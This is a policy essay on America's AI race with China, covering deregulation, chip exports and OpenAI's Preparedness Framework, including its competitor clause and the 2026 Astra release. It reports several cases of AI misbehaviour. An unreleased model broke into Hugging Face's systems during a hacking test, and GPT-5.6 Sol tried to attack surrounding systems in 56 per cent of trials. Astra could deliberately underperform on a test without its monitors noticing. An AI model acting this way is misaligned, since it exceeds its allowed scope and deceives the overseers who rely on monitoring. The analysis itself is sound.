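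America's AI Action Plan used the race to argue against regulation. It said that for the United States to keep its lead, the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It told agencies to identify and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden. The plan also called for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, although it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

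The plan kept a good deal of safety work. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists a defence research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Officials also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, to make it harder to build a dangerous virus.

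These are mostly tasks for government and researchers. Trump's advisers did not restore the requirement that developers report their test results, and CSET points out that the plan's main proposals were only proposals. Trump signed three orders the same day to carry out some of them. The orders sped up permits for data centres, promoted AI exports, and barred the government from buying "woke" AI.

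### The testing institute and the order of June 2026

In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name left out safety, but the centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities. In late 2026, it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told officials to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

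Money and leadership have been bigger problems for the centre than its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that América TeVé published in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began to ask why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI joined calls for more funding for the centre.

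By October, the White House was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to it directly, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings, while others hoped the centre would gain influence and funding. A government intent on beating China had a reason to fund the centre well, since it measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

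The administration made its largest move back towards safety after the American company Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. White House officials drafted an order asking developers to let the government examine such models for up to 90 days before release. Technology executives and some of Trump's advisers said this was too long. Trump cancelled a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

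In June Trump signed a version of the order that set the period at 30 days. It explicitly ruled out any requirement for a licence or for approval before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found that some of its tasks resembled those in Biden's order. The new arrangement could achieve more than Biden's in one respect, because officials can examine a model themselves instead of reading the developer's results. But developers take part voluntarily, and nobody has to disclose the test results. The White House also has not published the testing framework it completed in August. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and Sam Altman called the process productive.

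### The campaign against state laws

Without a federal law, states wrote their own. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* summarises what the two bills had in common. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and disclose the rules they set for their models' behaviour. They must also test whether a model could help to cause mass casualties, tell the government if it could, and not punish employees who report violations.

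Several Republicans and technology companies wanted Congress to override such laws, which American lawyers call preemption. The first serious attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, failed on 1 July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December Trump tried to act without Congress by signing *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he accused Biden of trying "to paralyze this industry". He created a group of government lawyers whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

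The administration also opposed state bills that had not yet passed. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to a leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill got no further. Seven months earlier, Trump's advisers had promised to leave prudent state laws alone, but it is hard to see which laws they meant if a disclosure bill from a Republican state did not qualify.

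The federal campaign has achieved little in law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts up to November 2026: the December order, a proposal to Congress in March and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of these is a statute, but the pressure had some effect even without a court ruling, as Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and from Elon Musk's company xAI. Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections.

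Congress returned to preemption in June 2026, when two representatives proposed a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia objected at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In July, the same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used, and barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

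Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Her revision may also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

### How companies used China

More than 10,000 people and organisations answered the government's request for ideas for the Action Plan. According to CSET, several major companies complained about a "patchwork" of state AI laws, and the plan's threat to withhold money from states closely matched what they had asked for. Google and many others also stressed that America needed immigration to keep its advantage in talent, but the plan did not mention immigration.

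Companies had warned about China well before Trump's return. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, Altman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Congress that regulation would slow American companies and help China, according to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*. By 2025, companies commonly used the idea of a race to praise the government. When the Action Plan came out, the head of the software company Box commended its "mission to win the AI race" in one of the industry statements collected by the American Presidency Project.

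Anthropic cited China as a reason for more restrictions, though on chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf that, of the factors America could control, advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important that could let China close the gap. "America should not power China's AI stack," he said. He asked the government to refuse sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that selling such chips to China helped American national security, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

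Each company's view of the national interest suited its business. Nvidia and AMD wanted customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that might otherwise go to them. These motives do not make either argument wrong, but they mean that a company's claims about what the AI race requires are weak evidence.

### Selling chips to China

The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2025, the second Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

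In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip. He had recently met President Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him for months. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the rule that followed in January. Officials would review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff.

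By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as a company with military links. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

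Far fewer chips reached China. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October. But China's government was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

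American policy tightened again in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. In the meantime, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, and the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. Leaders of both parties now support writing chip restrictions into the annual defence bill.

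Kessler defended the sales by saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", and Huang had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If the race is for market share, as parts of the Action Plan imply, exporting chips can be a way to win it. Alexander and Chhabra reply that China intends to make its own chips whatever America sells it, and Beijing's import restrictions suggest they are right.

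The sales make much less sense if the race is to build the best models. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, which projected that America would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China a newer chip then under discussion would have cut the ratio to about two. The administration did not go that far, and the few H200s that entered China cannot have had such an effect. The decision to allow the sales still shows how far officials were willing to put America's lead at risk.

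### The case for staying ahead

The strongest argument for racing concerns what a government could do with the best AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits their power. AI could remove that limit. It could also change the military balance quickly, because a state that controls a model with new targeting or hacking abilities could use them within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the security flaws.

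A lead in AI may also be self-reinforcing, because a country can use its best models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and AI. Anthropic believes this makes the next few years unusually important, and it describes two possible scenarios for 2028.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling its models. Its AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set rules and the influence to persuade China to cooperate on safety. In the second scenario, the United States has left the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and army, sells cheap systems around the world, and uses AI to get into critical networks abroad.

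Anthropic admits that a close race could make both companies and governments less careful, and sees this as another reason to seek a large lead. In the race model, however, a larger lead makes the leader safer unless the follower's enmity rises just as fast. In Anthropic's better scenario, China does not gain America's 2028 abilities until 2029 or 2030, which could make losing look intolerable in Beijing. Anthropic expects a large lead to produce cooperation and gives little attention to this danger.

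This is an argument for chip controls, secure laboratories and faster adoption, but a much weaker one against safety rules, unless those rules would substantially shorten the lead.

### What safety rules would cost

Alexander tried to calculate that cost. He estimated that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests AI models, about $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6's training to cost. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or about 1 per cent of training costs.

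Alexander estimated that the measures safety advocates want next, outside audits and chips that report their location, would add perhaps another 1 per cent to costs, bringing the total to 2 per cent. That would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. He treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years. If each equal multiplication of compute adds the same amount of time, a 2 per cent cost shortens the lead by three to six days. A 20 per cent cost would shorten it by one to two months, which would matter because most estimates put the lead at six or seven months.

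The weak point of Alexander's figures is that they do not capture delay well. If a government review takes 30 days and the developer cannot run its own tests at the same time, the review delays the developer by a month, however little money it requires. His figures also cover only rules that ask developers to test and disclose. A rule that made them hold back a model that failed its tests could cost far more. The race model depends on how much speed a developer loses for each unit of safety, and his figures suggest only that the first units slow a developer very little.

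A much larger estimate, the technology industry's best known, comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The group estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. These figures depend on its own assumptions.

The two estimates are compatible because they concern different laws. Alexander agrees that some regulation could hurt America in its competition with China, such as Colorado's 2024 law, which would have required yearly assessments from any school, hospital or business that used AI to make decisions about people. He thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly weaker AI to better use in factories and weapons, so rules that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI could weaken America's position. SB 53 and the RAISE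 Act cost less to comply with and apply only to a few very rich developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules of this second kind and left states free to regulate businesses that use AI, which is nearly the opposite of what a bill meant to keep America competitive would do.

Some safety rules might even help America's position. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which could make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

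### The missile gap and the size of the lead

Critics of the race often compare it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in nuclear missiles. Their fear contributed to a dangerous build-up as the United States added missiles to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the country had been ahead all along. Harvard International Review argues that AI could follow the same course, because the mere belief in a race can push companies and governments to neglect safety.

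The comparison is imperfect because American officials in the 1950s were wrong about who was ahead, whereas the Action Plan calls the AI race "America's to win" and evaluators agree that the United States leads. Chinese models are also close behind. In both cases, though, officials can overestimate a rival and respond in a way that gives it a reason to speed up.

In her article on the DeepSeek shock, Qian says the United States will probably never feel far enough ahead. When she visited Washington, people told her that America would be more comfortable slowing down if it had a bigger lead. She asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks this is because people keep finding other areas where China looks strong, so a lead in models never feels like enough.

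Chhabra warned the Senate that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Chhabra also emphasised China's large supply of science graduates. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Salaries at leading Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at American ones.

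Chhabra said that China lags meaningfully only in compute, and Qian similarly regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on Chinese AI. But they disagree about whether China's other strengths justify more urgency. Qian's conversations are anecdotal, but her thesis is easy to test. The US government could refute it by naming a lead at which it would accept slower development, but it has not done so.

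### Did the race drive the policy?

The AI race with China had some influence on US policy. Trump's advisers gave it as their reason for removing regulation, and CBS News attributes the administration's continued support for AI development to a prevailing belief that America must outpace China. Officials also acted on this belief by speeding up data centre construction, keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, and having CAISI measure Chinese models against American ones. Most outside observers consulted by The Hill in July 2025 thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

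However, a government that put winning first would have made several other decisions differently. It would probably have tried to attract foreign researchers, but the Action Plan did not mention immigration, a divisive subject among Trump's supporters. It would have wanted electricity from any source, but the plan left out solar and wind power. It would have increased the budget for catching chip smugglers, which Alexander puts at about $50 million a year. It would have been very reluctant to sell China the H200.

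Alexander noticed that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also favoured chip exports. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan's introduction, opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen export controls. Alexander concluded that such people are attached to a story about regulation stifling progress and are not really thinking about the race. A belief that market share is the real goal could also explain both positions, but it does not explain why the White House opposed Utah's bill, which would have cost developers little and had no obvious effect on exports.

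Other motives explain much of the policy record. Trump was already explicit about his dislike of regulation and "woke" AI in January 2025, before the race became the official justification. Companies wanted fewer state laws and more customers. Trump wanted good relations with Xi and gave Huang unusual personal support. The race gave these aims a patriotic justification. Trump also used it against unrelated opponents, saying that "China could not be happier" about Americans who objected to new data centres.

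China also put another goal ahead of catching up at the frontier. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend on Chinese chips, so it left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, even though they would have helped China catch up. Both governments were competing, but each gave up some speed for commercial or political reasons.

The racing half of assumption 4 therefore has moderate support. The United States declared a race, made winning it the stated aim of its policy, and cited that aim when it removed or opposed rules for developers. But Trump repealed Biden's order before making that argument, and he would probably have deregulated AI without a Chinese rival. He also accepted some government testing when a danger became visible in an American model, while the competition with China continued. The record shows that states race, but it does not prove the stronger claim that the race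 weakened America's safety rules.

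## How OpenAI and other developers tied their safety rules to competitors

After the United States dropped its reporting requirement in January 2025, no federal rule required American developers to test their models, and the most detailed limits were those the developers had written themselves. OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023, seven weeks after the Bletchley summit, and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer built a dangerous model without comparable protection. Such a provision, a competitor clause, is unusually direct evidence of race pressure because the company has stated in writing that its safeguards may depend on what its rivals do.

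### The framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of dangerous ability: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (which included a model copying itself or doing AI research without human help). Staff would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

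For example, a model that could carry out a cyberattack on its own, given a detailed plan, counted as high. OpenAI might train it to refuse such requests or offer it only to trusted users, then test it again. If the score stayed at high, OpenAI could keep working on the model but could not release it until the score fell to medium.

OpenAI planned to repeat these tests during training each time effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, had more than doubled. It promised independent audits of its test results. It also promised safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how its default responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The only other developers it mentioned were those with similar policies, and it wanted the industry to follow their example.

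### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is longer and differs on most of these points.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Score of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
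| At the critical level | Development continues only if safeguards bring the score down to high | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Testing | Repeated as effective compute doubles | Automated tests before each covered release, with deeper studies if advisers ask for them |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
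| Safety drills | At least yearly | No longer a priority |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards |

OpenAI now tracked a danger closely only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that society as a whole would have to deal with much of the problem. OpenAI would handle the rest through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, replied that society could not cope with what OpenAI had called critical persuasion in 2023, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It added that a company should track such a danger long before it arrives. That seems right, since OpenAI had included persuasion in 2023 as an early warning.

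Nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and long-range autonomy became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not routinely test for. OpenAI said it could not fully study nuclear risks by itself because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified.

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI lowered some thresholds and raised others. In 2023, a model had critical hacking ability if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". By 2025, doing so in many well-protected critical systems was enough, so a model would now reach the critical level sooner. For biology, the high level in 2023 included helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one. The 2025 definition covers only help that lets novices create known threats, and helping an expert develop a new threat counts as critical if the threat is highly dangerous.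 OpenAI also raised the critical threshold for AI research. In 2023, a model reached it by doing AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming one way to double computing efficiency. In 2025, it had to be a superhuman research scientist or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

OpenAI had a good technical reason to abandon the old scores. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests looks harmless when testers repeat the same tests, until someone finds a jailbreak. OpenAI therefore began to write separate reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called this structure more sensible and welcomed the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how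 sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. The 2023 scores were crude, but they gave outsiders a much more definite standard to hold OpenAI to than the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does.

Some of the improvements came from competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that it had drawn partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, and that its paired reports resembled those in Anthropic's policy. Supporters of a race to the top had hoped for this kind of copying, and it happened in the same revision that introduced the competitor clause.

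OpenAI listed 12 key changes at the end of the new framework. In that list, it admitted giving less priority to safety drills, but described the competitor clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and left out the weaker promise on outside audits.

### How the competitor clause works

The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with high or critical ability in one of OpenAI's three categories and does not use comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that category, on four conditions:

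- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons from marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models already pose. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing. OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the careless developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", the danger British officials had described in 2023.

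In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests and American models with 8 per cent. In a hypothetical case, three models have equally high hacking ability. A careless developer's model complies at DeepSeek's rate, while OpenAI's and a third developer's comply at the American rate. If an attacker tries all three and their responses are independent, the attacker fails only if all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.06 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 5 per cent.

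| | Careless developer complies | OpenAI complies | Third developer complies | Attacker gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 94% | 8% | 8% | 94.9% |
| OpenAI loosens | 94% | 50% | 8% | 97.2% |
| Third developer loosens | 94% | 50% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Careless developer improves | 8% | 50% | 50% | 77.0% |

OpenAI confirms that the careless developer's safeguards are weak, announces a change, and lets its compliance rate rise to 50 per cent. OpenAI is still far more protective than the careless developer, and attackers succeed only 2.3 percentage points more often, which it could plausibly describe as no meaningful increase. If the third developer has the same clause, it can make the same change and add only 1.3 points to the attackers' success rate. Each company that loosens its rules makes the next company's decision look less harmful.

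In the last row, the careless developer improves its safeguards. Attackers now succeed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent if the other two companies had never loosened theirs. If the fourth condition is a continuing duty, OpenAI would have to tighten its safeguards again, but it set no deadline. A developer could not recall model weights it had already published, so the justification for lower safeguards might never expire.

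The result also depends on how easily attackers switch models. For someone who only uses ChatGPT, the chance of getting help would rise from 8 to 50 per cent. A company that wants to loosen its safeguards therefore has a reason to assume that attackers try several models.

The fourth condition prevents a spiral because OpenAI cannot become less careful than the developer it is responding to. But it also means the least careful developer can set the minimum standard for everyone else. Without that condition, marginal-risk reasoning puts no limit on how far standards can fall. If each company treats a 5 per cent increase in total risk as negligible, and measures it against the risk at the time, ten such decisions raise the total by 63 per cent.

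OpenAI might answer that a conditional rule is more credible than an absolute one and could even discourage carelessness. In the Fudenberg and Koh models of competing firms, restraint can last if each firm responds to what the other does. But OpenAI said only when it might lower its safeguards because of another developer, and did not promise to raise them if others raised theirs.

### A less visible route

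OpenAI's ordinary release decisions also depend on competitors. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to this judgement, so a careless competitor could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases.

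OpenAI avoided this problem when it defined biological risk. It compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's later release cannot change the result. It could have fixed a minimum standard for safeguards in a similar way.

Other critics focused on who makes these decisions. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted OpenAI's promises by how strongly they bind the company, from actions that are allowed to actions that are required. They found that OpenAI's chief executive could reject the advisory committee's safety advice and deploy dangerous systems, especially if other developers deployed such systems. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, but they found no guarantee that it would hold the chief executive to account.

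Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them. This criticism is less useful because OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it has other policies for lesser harms. In both versions of the framework, the chief executive made the final decision and the board could reverse it, but the 2025 version made a competitor's behaviour an accepted reason for the decision.

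### Other developers' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies, not just OpenAI, measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time. Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause.

The grades also show that most companies had done little to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive specifically responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. An executive in that role could ask whether a competitor had changed the risk or only made a delay more expensive.

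Most of the twelve scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI had weakened its commitment to this since 2023, when it promised a continuous search for "unknown unknowns". In 2025 it promised only to review its categories periodically or when it learned something significant.

Stelling and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise without a record of what changed and why. OpenAI's list of changes provided part of that record, though it left out the audits. The scores Stelling and colleagues gave describe the frameworks at one moment, so they cannot show whether any developer acted more or less carefully as the competition intensified.

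### Testing time and missing reports

There is little evidence of what companies actually did in 2025, and much of it comes from critics and news reports. The Decoder mentioned reports from shortly before the April revision that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for this work at OpenAI, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

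OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued for more automated testing because reasoning methods let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a large new training run, and its tests had to keep up. This is a reasonable argument for faster tests, but in making it OpenAI also conceded that its release schedule shaped its testing. The company kept the slower studies by outside experts partly to check the automated tests. If it runs those studies less often, it will take longer to notice when the automated tests are wrong.

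A shorter review can be as good as a longer one, because a computer can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team several weeks. To tell whether OpenAI's reviews were efficient or rushed, outsiders would need to know how many tests it ran, how many people checked the results and how often a result delayed a release.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*, and critics said this reduced transparency. In the April announcement, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and named six earlier releases as examples, but not GPT-4.1. The promise depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases of which models the framework covers. A model with modest new abilities may not need a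 separate report, but that gives a company in a hurry a reason to describe its models' new abilities as modest.

OpenAI explained the clause by citing a "highly dynamic development landscape" and a growing number of laboratories building frontier models, but it did not name a competitor. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. The revision came 12 weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1. That timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but the wording of the clause is much stronger evidence of it.

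### The laws of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complied with California's law and the European code of practice. Harmful manipulation returned as a risk category, a year after OpenAI had removed persuasion, and so did nuclear and radiological weapons. The new rules covered single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much smaller than the disasters in the 2025 framework. They contained no competitor clause, and OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels.

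OpenAI called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and said that monitoring after release would often work better than testing beforehand, so the practical change may be small. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practices, including those that go beyond the law. If OpenAI ever used the competitor clause, it could still relax those practices only as far as the law permits. A law that also binds competitors partly removes the difficulty of holding to strict standards alone, which British officials raised in 2023.

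### Astra, the first critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. In a serious recent accident, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills.

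OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause on this occasion or any other. It could have used Anthropic as an excuse, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during tests. Instead, OpenAI slowed some of Astra's development, including by pausing certain training, and justified the release entirely by its own safeguards.

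In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the activity it monitored, and said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI recreated the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did.

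OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told the model to do badly on a test, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had seen this mainly in tests that encouraged evasion, but the weakness matters because Astra's safety case relies partly on monitoring.

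OpenAI also had trouble following its written rules. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. But when it declared that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version, which contained the competitor clause, and it had not finished the rewrite it announced in August. It therefore described the safeguards Astra needed and judged them sufficient in a single blog post, published two days before the release.

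The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had settled what the critical level required. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls. It could reply that it had specified those controls and was still unsure of Astra's level, but in its legal framework, published ten weeks earlier, it had said that it treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

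Competitors still influenced OpenAI's thinking. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that he felt urgency both to advance the technology and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios. Preparing for development elsewhere can justify better defences or a faster release, and OpenAI pursued both.

### Did competition lower safety?

The evidence for assumption 1, that competition makes developers under-invest in safety, is mixed, and the under-investment is clearer in the companies' promises than in their conduct. OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety rules, weakened its promise of outside audits and reportedly shortened its reviews. The clause shows that race pressure affected the rules, and the grades suggest that other companies reasoned similarly. But OpenAI apparently never used the clause, and in 2026 it spent more on safeguards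 and accepted delays while strong competitors were close behind.

Assumption 3, that faster progress worsens the pressure, has less support. It fits the 2025 revision, when OpenAI changed its testing because it was releasing models more often. But in 2026, when OpenAI said progress was even faster, the company tightened its safeguards. One likely reason is that the danger had become real. When OpenAI relaxed its rules in April 2025, its tests showed that even its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm through biology or hacking, so the weaker promises added little risk at the time. By August 2026, one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

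## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI. In 2023 it pledged to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, and many people regarded this as the company's defining commitment. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, partly because it expected competitors to continue regardless. The pledge is therefore the most direct test of assumption 2, that companies do not keep safety promises they make alone.

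### The promise of September 2023

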